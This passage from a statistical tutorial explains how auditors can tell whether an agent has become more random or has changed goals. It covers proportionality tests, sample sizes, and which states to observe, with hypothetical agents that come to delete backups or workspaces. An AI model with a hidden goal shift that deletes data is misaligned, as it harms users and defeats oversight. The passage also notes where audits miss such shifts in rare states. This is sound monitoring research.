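| Results sent to the electronic record | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Results for about 20 medicines | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

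If the pharmacists and doctors had differed only in how random their choices were, all the ratios would be equal apart from sampling error. They range from 0.43 to 1.94, with the pharmacists caring more about having some test and the doctors more about how the results arrive. The individual weights are imprecise with so few people, but the spread fits the reported difference in preferences. McDermott and colleagues found no difference between choices made for a patient with joint pain and for one with low mood. With 235 people in total, this is weaker evidence that preferences were the same.

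In *Public preferences regarding data linkage for research*, Tully, Bernsten and colleagues (2020) found a pattern closer to a common factor. They asked 1,004 people in Scotland and 974 in Sweden when researchers should be allowed to combine anonymised health records with other data. Twelve of the 15 weights were larger in Scotland, which suggests the Scots chose less randomly. The other three weights, for who oversees the research, were 0.82, 0.58 and 0.23 times the Swedish ones.

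Tully and colleagues then fitted a model with a scale difference and separate preferences in each country. If every preference could differ, the model would have one more parameter than the data can determine, so they assumed that both countries cared equally about the purpose of the research. The Scottish scale came out 27% higher, with a p-value of 0.052. After this adjustment, only the differences in preferences about oversight remained significant.

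These results depend on the assumption that the two countries have the same views on purpose. Both weights for purpose were 1.27 times as large in Scotland, which is where the 27% comes from. Tully and colleagues chose purpose because the countries didn't seem to differ on it, although their table marks one of the two weights as different at the 5% level. If they had assumed equal views on oversight instead, the Scots would have appeared more random, and nearly everything else would have looked like a difference in preferences. An auditor who uses this method needs an independent reason to believe that the chosen preference stayed the same.

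### Why a fitted line can mislead

It is tempting to estimate $k$ by ordinary regression, fitting a straight line through the origin to the plotted points. With estimated log-odds, this makes the slope too small. Ordinary regression assumes that the values on the horizontal axis are exact. Sampling error spreads the old log-odds out horizontally, which flattens the line. If $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the error in the old log-odds $\ell_j$, the slope is on average about

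$$k \times \frac{\sum_j \ell_j^2}{\sum_j \ell_j^2 + \sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

Statisticians call this *regression dilution*. Errors in the new log-odds make the slope less precise but don't pull it in either direction.

Suppose an agent has not changed. In each of many two-action states, its true log-odds are 1 or −1, and the auditor has 20 earlier choices per state. The error variance is then about 0.25, so the slope is about $1/1.25 = 0.8$, and the auditor would conclude that the temperature had risen by a quarter. More states would only make this wrong answer more precise. A warning sign is that swapping the axes also gives a slope of about 0.8, as if the temperature had been higher in the earlier period as well.

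The common-factor fit described above avoids the problem, because it treats the old log-odds as unknown and estimates them together with $k$. A simpler remedy is to split the old choices in each state at random into two halves, A and B, and compute

$$\hat{k} = \frac{\sum_j \ell_j^{A}\,\ell'_j}{\sum_j \ell_j^{A}\,\ell_j^{B}}$$

The errors in the two halves are independent, so on average they do not inflate the denominator. When an auditor can read exact probabilities from a language model, as in the sharpening experiment described earlier, the old log-odds contain no sampling error, so ordinary regression does not have this bias.

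### Does tiredness only make people more random?

Studies of tiredness are closer to an auditor's problem than comparisons between countries or professions are, because they follow the same people over time. In *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states*, Bansback, Hole and colleagues (2014) asked 1,799 people in Britain to make 15 choices between two health states, each lasting a given number of years. They compared the first five choices with the middle five and the last five. All weights shrank to 0.92 times their initial size in the middle five and 0.87 times in the last five, so the temperature was about 9% and 15% higher than in the first five. A test of equal scales, calculated from the published log-likelihoods, gives a statistic of 12.4 on two degrees of freedom (p = 0.002).

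The test narrowly rejected stable preferences. Three separate models with 21 weights each have 63 parameters, and a common model with two relative scales has 23, which leaves 40 degrees of freedom. The test statistic was 56.78, giving a p-value of 0.04. Yet the three batches' implied values for 3,125 health states had correlations of 0.985 or higher. Either preferences changed slightly or the result is due to chance. The test also treated each person's 15 answers as independent, so a p-value this close to the threshold is not reliable.

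Bradley and Daly had earlier studied tiredness among 243 people who each chose between pairs of train services about 13 times. By the last choices, the scale had fallen to about a quarter of its value at the second choice. Fitting a separate model at each position in the sequence improved the log-likelihood by 33 units for 45 extra parameters, which Bradley and Daly describe as not significant. But the likelihood-ratio statistic is twice that improvement, or 66, which has a p-value of 0.02 on 45 degrees of freedom. The number of extra parameters should also be 42, because the separate models have 60 (four weights at each of 15 positions) and the common model has 18 (four weights and 14 relative scales). That lowers the p-value to 0.01. By the usual standard, tiredness did more than add randomness, although these answers weren't independent either.

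In practice, allowing for differences in scale had little effect on the estimated preferences. Bradley and Daly estimated that people valued an hour of travel time at 11.60 guilders before this adjustment and 11.56 guilders after it.

Rankings gave a much clearer result. About 300 Stockholm bus commuters ranked nine versions of a bus service in each of three experiments. Bradley and Daly treated each ranking as a series of choices, first of the best option, then of the best one left, and so on. Choices between the lower-ranked options were much more random. Fitting a separate model to each rank improved the log-likelihood by 175, 108 and 180 units, with 36, 30 and 42 extra parameters. People therefore took less care over the worst options and also weighed the features differently.

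To check that the method wasn't producing these results, Bradley and Daly simulated rankings by people whose preferences and randomness stayed the same throughout. The separate models then gained only 15, 11 and 22 units, close to the half-unit per extra parameter that chance should give. An auditor can do the same by simulating many data sets from the fitted common-factor model. The fraction whose statistic exceeds the observed one is a p-value that doesn't rely on the chi-squared approximation.

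### Why a pass is not proof

A test may fail to reject the common factor because it had too few data. The researchers in Beijing didn't detect a difference with 690 choices for each style of question, which doesn't justify their claim that the result "means that the coefficient parameters are identical".

Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, give two examples of misleading passes. In the first, 318 people chose between projects to compensate for damage to marine wildlife, and the researchers separated out 68 who seemed to choose at random. The test didn't reject the hypothesis that these people's preferences were proportional to those of the other 250 (statistic 8.34, four degrees of freedom, p = 0.08). But the best-fitting relative scale was 0.00000002. Any preferences would fit with a factor that close to zero, so the pass was no evidence of what the 68 people wanted.

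The second example is harder to spot. Davis and colleagues simulated two groups of 5,000 people who chose between options with four features. One group cared about all four. The other chose more randomly and didn't care about two of them. The test statistic was 0.02 on three degrees of freedom, with a p-value of 0.9995 and a believable relative scale of 0.32. The test missed the difference because the first group's preferences for those two features were already weak, and about a third of a weak preference is hard to distinguish from none. Davis and colleagues recommend reporting the scale and the rescaled weights for every group. An auditor should also report a confidence interval for $k$, and should not read much into a pass if the interval comes close to zero.

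An *equivalence test* reverses the usual burden of proof. The auditor first sets a tolerance, the largest departure from proportionality that would not matter, and assumes that the true departure is larger unless the data show otherwise. Usually, the auditor computes a 90% confidence interval for the departure and accepts proportionality only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. This limits the chance of wrongly accepting proportionality to 5%.

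For the commuter, a convenient measure of departure is the new log-odds of cycling over the bus minus the value they should have if the same factor applies to both contrasts:

$$g = \ell'_1 - \frac{\ell_1}{\ell_2}\,\ell'_2$$

where contrast 1 is cycling over the bus and contrast 2 is the bus over a taxi. Suppose the auditor sets the tolerance at 0.25, which is enough to turn an even choice into one of 56% to 44%. The table applies both tests to data that match the expected shares exactly, with 1,000 or 100 mornings per period.

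| What changed | Mornings per period | p-value for a common factor | 90% interval for $g$ | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature doubled | 1,000 | 0.96 | −0.19 to 0.21 | Proportional within tolerance |
| Temperature doubled | 100 | 0.99 | −0.63 to 0.64 | Undecided |
| Cycling worth 0.5 less | 1,000 | 0.001 | −0.77 to −0.21 | Not proportional |
| Cycling worth 0.5 less | 100 | 0.30 | −1.39 to 0.41 | Undecided |

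With 100 mornings, the ordinary test passes the commuter in both cases, including the one whose preferences changed. The equivalence test accepts neither. (The intervals are rough with so few taxi trips, but they are far too wide for this to matter.)

With more than two contrasts, the auditor can compute an interval for each one and require all of them to lie within the tolerance. The auditor has to set the tolerance before seeing the data, because otherwise it is easy to choose one that gives the desired answer. The tolerance should also depend on the stakes, since a shift of 0.25 may be harmless in a choice between two phrasings but serious in a choice between asking for permission and going ahead without it.

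With enough data, the ordinary test can reject exact proportionality while the equivalence test shows that the departure is too small to matter. If the auditor has a language model's exact next-token probabilities, the log-odds have no sampling error. Any departure beyond rounding error then refutes exact proportionality for those states, and the auditor must use the tolerance to decide whether the departure is large enough to count as a change in preferences.

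## How many choices must be observed?

A proportionality test can miss a change of goal because the record of choices is too short. The number of choices an auditor needs depends mainly on how rarely the agent takes the actions in question and how small a departure from proportionality the auditor wants to detect.

### The precision of one log-odds

Suppose an agent makes $n$ independent choices in one state and takes action $a$ with probability $p_a$. The count of $a$ has mean $np_a$ and variance $np_a(1-p_a)$. A small error in a count changes its logarithm by the error divided by the mean, so the logarithm has a variance of about $(1-p_a)/(np_a)$. The counts of $a$ and $b$ are also negatively correlated, because a choice of one is not a choice of the other, and this adds $2/n$ to the variance of the difference between their logarithms. The total simplifies:

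$$\text{Var}(\hat\ell) \approx \frac{1-p_a}{np_a} + \frac{1-p_b}{np_b} + \frac{2}{n} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{p_a} + \frac{1}{p_b}\right)$$

If the agent takes each of two actions half the time, 400 choices give a standard error of 0.1 in the log-odds. If it takes one of them with probability 0.001, the same precision requires about 100,000 choices, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the rarer action, which has to occur about 100 times. Naseh and colleagues recovered a hidden temperature with 10,000 queries, but that many would give a standard error of 0.32 for such an action. This is a serious problem for audits because the actions that most worry an auditor, such as deleting a backup, are often rare.

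### A worked example

The *power* of a test is the probability that it rejects a hypothesis that is in fact false. Researchers often aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. Take the agent whose log-odds of A and B over C are 2 and 1, and suppose that A loses value while the temperature stays the same. The Wald test uses the cross-product

$$D = \ell'_A\,\ell_B - \ell'_B\,\ell_A$$

where each $\ell$ is a log-odds over C. If A's log-odds fall to 1, then $D = 1 \times 1 - 1 \times 2 = -1$. To find the variance of $D$, the auditor works out how strongly it responds to an error in each count, squares that response and divides it by the action's probability:

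$$n\,\text{Var}(D) \approx \frac{\ell_B'^2}{p_A} + \frac{\ell_A'^2}{p_B} + \frac{(\ell'_A-\ell'_B)^2}{p_C} + \frac{\ell_B^2}{p'_A} + \frac{\ell_A^2}{p'_B} + \frac{(\ell_A-\ell_B)^2}{p'_C}$$

The first three terms come from the old record and the last three from the new one, with $n$ choices in each. For 80% power, $D$ must lie 2.80 standard errors from zero. The threshold for significance is 1.96, and the other 0.84 ensures that four samples in five exceed it. The required $n$ is therefore $2.80^2$, or about 7.85, times $n\,\text{Var}(D)/D^2$.

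| | A's log-odds fall from 2 to 1 | A's log-odds fall from 2 to 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $D$ | −1 | −0.2 |
| Old record's part of $n\,\text{Var}(D)$ | 5.6 | 21.9 |
| New record's part | 18.3 | 25.8 |
| Total | 23.9 | 47.6 |
| Choices needed in each period | 187 | 9,342 |

The smaller change lowers A's share of choices from 66.5% to 61.9%, and detecting it takes 50 times as much data. A factor of 25 arises because $D$ is a fifth as large and the required sample grows with the inverse square of $D$. The remaining factor of two arises because the variance is lower when A's log-odds fall to 1, since C becomes more common and errors in the old count of C cancel out of $D$. With 190 choices per period, the test would detect the smaller change about 7% of the time, barely more often than it gives a false alarm.

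### The general method

With more contrasts, the auditor needs the distribution of the test statistic when the hypothesis is false. Cochran, Yuan and Rathouz (2025), in *General measures of effect size to calculate power and sample size*, review the standard result for Wald tests. The statistic approximately follows a *noncentral chi-squared* distribution, which lies further to the right the larger its *noncentrality* $\lambda = nf^2$. Here $f^2$ measures how far the truth is from the hypothesis, relative to the sampling error of one observation. For the proportionality test,

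$$f^2 = \mathbf{D}^T (n\mathbf{V})^{-1}\mathbf{D}, \qquad \text{power} = 1 - F_{m-1,\,\lambda}(c)$$

where $c$ is the ordinary 5% threshold for $m-1$ degrees of freedom and $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the noncentral distribution. The auditor finds the noncentrality $\Delta$ that gives the desired power and sets $n = \Delta/f^2$. *Robust Power and Sample Size Calculations in Quasi-likelihood Models* (2026) uses the same formula and then simulates 10,000 data sets of the calculated size to see how often the test really rejects, a check that auditors can copy.

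For the likelihood-ratio test, University of Toronto's *Power via Non-centrality Parameters* gives

$$\lambda = 2n\sum_i \pi_i \ln\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i(M)}$$

where $\pi_i$ are the true probabilities and $\pi_i(M)$ the closest ones that the hypothesis allows. For the larger change in A, this leads to about 180 choices per period, close to the Wald figure. The agreement isn't guaranteed for every kind of test. *An improved sample size calculation method for score tests* (2020) warns that a power calculation made for the Wald test can be wrong for the score test, another common test, and vice versa.

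SAS's *The POWER Procedure* describes a way to avoid the algebra, which is to run the planned test on an "exemplary" data set that represents the expected result and obtain the noncentrality from the statistic. The commuter's counts in the previous section were such a data set. When cycling lost 0.5 in value, 1,000 mornings per period gave a statistic of 10.9, which corresponds to a power of 91%. About 720 mornings per period would give 80%, and 100 would give only 18%.

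Showing that a departure from proportionality is small takes more data than detecting a large one. If the commuter's temperature had doubled and nothing else had changed, an equivalence test with a tolerance of 0.25 would accept proportionality in about 31% of samples of 1,000 mornings per period. An 80% chance of passing requires about 2,050 mornings per period. The earlier example passed because its counts matched the expected shares exactly.

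For rough planning, Cochran and colleagues give an approximation that uses only the average probability $p$ of an action and the size $\phi$ of the change in its log-odds. When a state has two actions and the two records are equally long, $f^2 \approx p(1-p)\phi^2/4$ per choice. Detecting a log-odds shift of 0.5 from an even split takes about 250 choices in each period. This sample size is for detecting *any* change in the log-odds, so an auditor can use it to judge whether a state can contribute useful information, but not whether the full proportionality test will have enough power.

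### Many contrasts

Adding contrasts that the change did not affect makes the overall test less sensitive, because the threshold rises to allow for chance variation in each of them. Maddock and Bristow (2008) tabulate the effect. At a noncentrality of 10, power is 81.5% with two degrees of freedom, 54.2% with ten and 40.2% with twenty. Reaching 80% power requires a noncentrality of about 21 with twenty degrees of freedom, but only 7.85 with one.

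However, unaffected contrasts help to estimate the common factor. If the auditor already knew from a large record of choices in other states that $k$ was 1, they could check A and B directly for any change, and would need only about 83 choices per period to detect the fall in A's log-odds from 2 to 1.

Whether to add up the evidence or look for the largest departure depends on whether the change is concentrated in a few contrasts or spread across many. Suppose $k$ is known and an auditor has 100 independent contrasts, one of which has departed by four standard errors. A chi-squared test on the total detects this 29% of the time. A test of the largest departure, with its threshold raised to allow for 100 comparisons, detects it about 70% of the time. If the same total noncentrality is spread evenly, each contrast departs by only 0.4 standard errors. The chi-squared test still has 29% power,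 but the power of the test of the largest departure falls to 10%.

*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (2010) analyses this trade-off for large numbers of effects. It also studies *higher criticism*, a test for an excess of small p-values, which can succeed when a few effects are real but none is large enough to stand out. An auditor who doesn't know what a new objective would affect should probably combine higher criticism with a test on the total, correcting for having run two tests, to cover both concentrated and widespread changes.

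### Actions that never occur

An action with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 choices, and its estimated log-odds are then infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a count to every action before taking logarithms. Walter (1985), in *Small sample estimation of log odds ratios from logistic regression*, found that always adding the half count usually gave less bias and a smaller average squared error than adding it only when a zero occurs.

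The correction can make an agent with strong preferences seem less random just because the new record is longer. Suppose an agent chooses action *a* over *b* every time, in an old record of 100 choices and a new one of 1,000. The corrected log-odds of *a* over *b* are $\ln(100.5/0.5) = 5.30$ in the old record and $\ln(1000.5/0.5) = 7.60$ in the new. The auditor would estimate a common factor of 1.43 and conclude that the agent had become less random, although the only known difference is the length of the records.

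Confidence intervals based on the correction also miss large log-odds too often. Agresti (1999), in *On Logit Confidence Intervals for the Odds Ratio with Small Samples*, studied the log odds *ratio*, which for an auditor is the new log-odds minus the old. With ten observations in each group, nominal 95% intervals worked well until the true value exceeded about 2.4, and deteriorated seriously beyond 4. The most extreme possible data give an interval that ends at about 10.1, so no interval can contain a larger value. Agresti recommends leaving the interval open-ended on the side where a zero count makes arbitrarily large values plausible. He also prefers to add to each count in proportion to its expected value if the two groups were alike, so that common actions get more than rare ones. With this method, the intervals didn't deteriorate seriously until about 7.5, even when they weren't open-ended.

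Combining many small tables is riskier still, because a small bias in each can add up. Weber, Knapp and colleagues note in *Zero-cell corrections in random-effects meta-analyses* that researchers still add small counts when they pool studies, even though it is well known that they should not. For a proportionality test over many states, it is better to fit the common-factor model by maximum likelihood, which needs no correction because an action with a count of zero contributes nothing to the log-likelihood. The chi-squared approximation may still be poor, in which case the auditor should simulate the p-value.

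### Repeated choices and repeated checks

All the sample sizes so far assume independent choices. Suppose an agent faces the same state $c$ times in each run, and any two of those choices have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the estimated shares is then multiplied by

$$1 + (c-1)\rho$$

With 50 choices per run and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 5.9, so the 187 choices in the worked example become about 1,100, or 22 runs. Longer runs hardly help, because a run with this correlation never gives more information than ten independent choices. The auditor can estimate $\rho$ from a few pilot runs. *A new robust approach for multinomial logistic regression with complex design model* (2021) derives Wald-type tests for data from complex sampling designs, along with a formula for the sample size that gives a chosen power. If the agent is a language model, a simpler solution is to restart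 it from exactly the same text and record one choice each time.

Checking repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor runs a 5% test on one contrast at ten equally spaced points as data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and with unlimited checks it approaches certainty. For ten planned checks, the auditor can use a threshold of 0.5% each time. The required noncentrality at the last check then rises from 7.85 to 13.3, so the worked example requires about 320 choices per period instead of 187.

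An auditor who monitors an agent with no fixed end date needs an *anytime-valid* test, which limits the overall chance of a false alarm however often the auditor looks. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) provides one that compares behaviour scores from a baseline model and a later one. The auditor can set a tolerance for changes too small to matter, and the test will eventually detect any larger change that its distance measure can register. But a higher temperature can shift these scores as easily as a new goal can. The test is therefore useful as an alarm, after which the auditor should collect fresh choices and test those for proportionality.

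### Evidence from simulations

Hoetker (2004), in *Confounded Coefficients*, simulated two groups that each made 500 choices between two options. When the groups differed only in noise, a likelihood-ratio test that allowed for different noise levels wrongly reported different preferences in about 50 of 1,000 data sets, the rate expected at the 5% level. When the second group had 40% more noise and also put 20% more weight on one of two features, the test detected the difference in preferences in 619 of 1,000 data sets. Reaching 80% power would take about 770 choices per group, according to the noncentrality formula. When the groups had equal preferences but one had 40% more noise, the test for a difference in noise was significant in only about half the data sets.

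Hoetker also compared the ratio of the two weights across groups. This test detected the 20% difference in 614 of 1,000 data sets with 1,000 choices in total, and in 411 of 1,000 data sets with 100 choices. The second figure is suspiciously high, though Hoetker treats it as a loss of power. A tenth of the data should give a tenth of the noncentrality, and so a power of about 11%. Many of the 411 detections are probably false alarms, since ratios of imprecisely estimated weights are unstable.

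Estimating a separate scale for every individual takes far more data. *Extending the Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Feit, 2009) simulated 600 people choosing among three options with nine features, where both preferences and scale varied from person to person. With 10 choices per person, the fitting procedure produced no estimates. The typical error in the average preference weights was 1.11 with 20 choices per person, 0.31 with 50 and 0.19 with 100. Offering ten options instead of three cut the error at 50 choices from 0.31 to 0.13. Increasing the sample from 200 to 1,000 people greatly improved the estimates for the population, but the estimates of each person's scale improved much less.

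With few choices per person, Feit's model also overestimated how much scale varied. The model could predict some simulated people's choices perfectly, so, as in the zero-count problem, their data didn't rule out extremely large log-odds.

Feit's 50 choices from each of 600 people make 30,000 in total. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) used language models to repeat six published political-science experiments, which had between 7,035 and 34,000 choices each. An auditor comparing only one agent with its earlier self has fewer unknowns to estimate and can manage with fewer choices.

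### When the auditor can read the probabilities

An auditor who can read a language model's next-token probabilities directly has no sampling error within a state. A single evaluation gives the log-odds of every pair of tokens, including those that would take 100,000 samples to estimate. Evaluating the same text again adds no information, so the sample size that matters is the number of states.

Suppose the auditor draws $N$ states at random from those the agent meets and finds none where the log-odds depart from the common factor by more than the tolerance. If a share $q$ of all states exceeded the tolerance, the chance of drawing none of them would be $(1-q)^N$. This chance is 5% when $q$ is about $3/N$, so after drawing 300 states and finding none that exceed the tolerance, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all states do. Whether that is good enough depends on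 how the agent is used. If 1% of states exceeded the tolerance, an agent that made 50 decisions per run in randomly drawn states would meet at least one such state in 39% of runs.

When setting the tolerance, the auditor should also consider how rare an action is. A shift of 1 in log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 0.1% only to 0.27%. Even that small rise can matter, since if the action is deleting a backup and the agent could take it at a million decisions, the agent would delete about 1,700 more backups.

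When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, direct access doesn't remove sampling error from the final answers, because nobody can list every line of reasoning that leads to an answer. The auditor has to run the model repeatedly and count the answers, so the sample sizes for counted choices apply again.

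## Which states must be observed?

When a proportionality test finds a common factor, the result applies only to the contrasts in the record. If a change of reward affects only a state that the agent rarely meets, it will look exactly like a change of temperature in even a very long record of common states.

Suppose a commuter's temperature has doubled and the commuter has also come to dislike the bus in snow. It snows on one morning in 500, and cycling is impossible when it does. The commuter used to take the bus on 95% of snowy mornings and now takes a taxi on 95% of them. The weather doesn't depend on how the commuter travels, so future snowy mornings add the same amount to the value of every action today, and this amount cancels in the log-odds. All four log-odds on dry and rainy mornings therefore halve exactly. A test that uses only these mornings will accept a common factor of 0.5,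 apart from the usual false alarms, however many mornings the observer records.

Including the snowy mornings hardly helps, because a record of 1,000 mornings contains two of them on average and has a 14% chance of containing none. If the commuter took the bus on both snowy mornings in the old record and a taxi on both in the new one, these choices would add only about 5.1 to the likelihood-ratio statistic. With five contrasts, the statistic must exceed 9.5 to reject the temperature-only hypothesis, so the test would not reject it if the other mornings matched their expected shares. The observer has to seek out snowy mornings to detect the change.

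### Which contrasts are worth measuring?

For one contrast, the departure from a common factor is $\ell' - \hat{k}\ell$, where $\hat{k}$ is an estimate from other states. Its variance is about

$$\text{Var}(\ell') + k^2\,\text{Var}(\ell) + \ell^2\,\text{Var}(\hat{k})$$

The last term is zero when $\ell = 0$, so an error in $\hat{k}$ doesn't matter if the agent was indifferent between the two actions. The table shows how many choices an auditor needs in states with two actions when the temperature has barely changed. The third column is calculated for 80% power at the 5% level, assuming $k$ is known.

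| Old log-odds | Share of the favourite | Choices per period to detect a shift of 0.2 | Choices per period to estimate $k$ with a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1,600 | Impossible |
| 1 | 73% | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 5,100 | 460 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 22,000 | 710 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 160,000 | 2,300 |

Each log-odds has a variance of $4/n$ at even odds, so the difference between old and new has a variance of $8/n$. The required $n$ is then $7.85 \times 8 / 0.2^2 = 1{,}570$, which rounds to the figure of 1,600. If the temperature has doubled, an error in the old log-odds counts half as much, and about 980 choices are enough.

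Detecting a change of reward thus takes the fewest observations with near-indifferent pairs, but these give no information about $k$, which is best estimated from moderate preferences. Vågerö and Sundberg (2004), in *Logistic regression in three-point designs*, reach the same result for drug trials, where the dose takes the place of the old log-odds. The steepness of the response is easiest to estimate from doses at which 8.3% and 91.7% of patients respond (log-odds of −2.4 and 2.4), and the midpoint from doses at which about half respond. Vågerö and Sundberg also warn that with only ten patients at each of three doses and response rates of 10%, 50% and 90%, the estimated steepness has a 12% chance of being infinite.

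Near-certain choices provide little information for either purpose, so a test that relies on them needs many observations. *Simulation in discrete choice models evaluation* (2024) notes that survey questions with one clearly superior option carry almost no information, and that efficient surveys avoid them. As a general guide, Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, recommend conditions in which the probability of a response is between 0.15 and 0.85. An auditor can't always follow this advice, because dangerous actions are often rare.

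The best states to observe also depend on the new temperature, which the auditor doesn't know yet. Atkinson and Woods show that a design suited to a steepness of 0.5 has an efficiency of 5.7% if the steepness is really 2, so it needs about 17 times as many observations as the best design. An auditor who chose states to suit the old temperature would face the same problem if the temperature had since fallen to a quarter of its old value. It is safer to include states with preferences of several strengths, or to collect a small sample first and use it to choose the remaining states.

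Near-indifferent pairs have a drawback too, because trivial changes in wording can change the choice. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments with a stated return and risk, answering with a single token. Moving an option within the list could change how much a model favoured it, and so could adding a third option that was worse in every respect. The models' ranking of the options stayed fairly stable, but the strength of their preferences varied, which affected their choices only near indifference. An auditor should therefore keep even the order of the options the same in both periods.

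### A temperature change alters which states occur

Pooling choices from different states is misleading even when the mix of states is fixed. In tasks with several steps, a temperature change also alters the mix, because the agent's earlier choices determine which states it reaches.

For example, a software agent might issue ten commands and then either save or delete its workspace. At each step, the log-odds of the correct command over a wrong one are 4, and a single wrong command corrupts the workspace. The log-odds of deleting are −3 if the workspace is intact and 3 if it is corrupted. The table shows what happens when the temperature doubles.

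| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that end with a corrupted workspace | 16.6% | 71.9% |
| Log-odds of deleting an intact workspace | −3 | −1.5 |
| Log-odds of deleting a corrupted workspace | 3 | 1.5 |
| Runs that end in deletion | 19.8% | 63.9% |
| Log-odds of deletion over all runs | −1.40 | 0.57 |

Within each state the log-odds halve, as expected. When all runs are pooled, however, they change sign, which makes it look as though the agent has come to prefer deleting. The agent deletes more often mainly because it makes more mistakes earlier, and these lead to a state in which it already preferred to delete.

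*Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* (2025) describes a program that learns a game partly by playing at several temperatures, which leads it to visit a wider range of positions. An auditor who controls an agent's temperature could similarly raise it to reach unusual states, then return it to normal and record what the agent does in those states.

### Logs or chosen states?

Logs of ordinary use are easy to collect and show the agent in real situations, but they contain few rare states and many near-certain choices. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a small set of test queries can miss a failure. Users may send a different mix of queries than the test set contains, or so many queries that even a very unlikely failure occurs.

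Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of a bad output for each test query, then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest in a larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. An auditor could try the same method on the largest departures from a common factor, but Jones and colleagues tested it only on the probabilities of particular behaviours.

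The auditor can instead place the agent in chosen states. With a language model, the auditor can take text from the logs, restart the old and new versions from it, and record many choices from each. The states are then realistic, both versions face the same ones, and rare states get as many observations as common ones. The auditor can also write new texts for situations missing from the logs, although the agent may behave differently if the text seems artificial.

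A search can help find the states that matter. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found that language models' errors on simple arithmetic problems were concentrated in a few inputs. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b-low occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. Their method samples more heavily where it has found errors, then gives those inputs less weight so that the estimated overall error rate is still correct. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling. But it has to find some errors before it can concentrate on them, and Kim and colleagues left out cases where errors were too rare. Such a search would be good at mapping a cluster of changed states but could easily miss an isolated one.

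A log cannot contain states that the agent cannot reach. Skalse and colleagues note that if a new environment has very different reachable states, the reward inferred there depends mostly on the inference method's built-in assumptions. They suggest combining behaviour from several environments to reduce the ambiguity.

Agents with a temperature near zero leave even more undetermined, because they hardly ever enter some reachable states. Skalse and colleagues show that if an agent always acts optimally, rewards in the states it doesn't visit can be almost anything, as long as they don't make going there worthwhile. Experimenters can observe the missing choices by placing the agent in those states.

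### Predicting choices in other states

An auditor can estimate $k$ in some states and use it to predict choices in the rest. Busemeyer and Wang (2000), in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, recommend this kind of test for models of human choice. The researcher fits a model under one set of conditions and then, without refitting, predicts behaviour under another. In one example, a flexible curve described how often people would buy products of low and medium value better than a simple S-shaped curve did, but it was much worse at predicting purchases of more valuable products. *Comparison of decision learning models using the generalization criterion method* (2008) applied the same idea, estimating each participant's parameters from one gambling task and using them to predict that participant's choices in another.

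The common-factor hypothesis suits this method because it predicts the new log-odds in any state from just the old log-odds and $\hat{k}$. But the hypothesis of one factor per state predicts nothing about a state where the auditor hasn't seen the new choices.

Before looking at the new choices, the auditor should divide the states into those used to estimate $k$ and those held out. Busemeyer and Wang advise that a carefully designed split is usually more revealing than a random one. The states used to estimate $k$ should be ones where the agent has moderate preferences. The held-out states should include some where the agent is nearly indifferent between two options, and those where a new goal would do the most harm.

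Suppose the first group gives $\hat{k} = 0.50$ with a standard error of 0.02, and the auditor has 50 held-out states with two actions and 1,000 choices per period in each. Two of them might look like this:

| Old log-odds | Predicted | Observed | Departure | Standard error | Departure in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 0.17 | −2.4 |

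With 50 comparisons, two or three unchanged states would exceed the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors by chance. Dividing the 5% significance level by 50 raises the threshold to 3.29. The first state clearly departs from the prediction and the second doesn't, although both departures are the same size. This correction is valid even though all the predictions share the same $\hat{k}$, because the chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the separate chances. (For states with more than two actions, the auditor can combine each state's contrasts into one test and still divide by the number of states.)

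The largest of 50 departures is likely an overestimate, so the auditor should collect fresh choices in that state before drawing conclusions. If many held-out states depart in the same direction, the preferences in the first group may be the ones that changed, which would make $\hat{k}$ wrong. Estimating $k$ from the held-out states and using it to predict choices in the first group can help check this.

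### What a random sample can rule out

Choosing states carefully helps find violations, but only random sampling shows how common they are. The previous section's limit of about $3/N$, or 1% for 300 random states without a violation, assumes that the auditor would detect every violation. If the auditor detects each one only with probability $d$, the limit becomes $3/(dN)$. With 300 states and 80% power in each, it rises to about 1.25%. Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it.

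*SignalCount* (2026) points out that drawing without replacement makes a sample with no violations slightly less likely, so the limit is conservative. If an auditor finds one violation instead of none, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

The limit applies only to the population from which the auditor drew the states. If those states came from old logs and the agent now reaches different ones, the auditor needs a new sample. The limit is also much weaker for subgroups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug researchers can apply the rule to a single age group or sex. If only 30 of an auditor's 300 states involve passwords, up to about 10% of all such states could still violate the common factor. This matters for trained models, whose changes may be concentrated in a few kinds of text.

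A limit of 1% also doesn't rule out the commuter's change of mind about snow, which affects only 0.2% of mornings. A random sample of 300 mornings has a 55% chance of containing no snowy ones. Lowering the limit to 0.2% would take about 1,500 mornings.

### When the temperature varies by state

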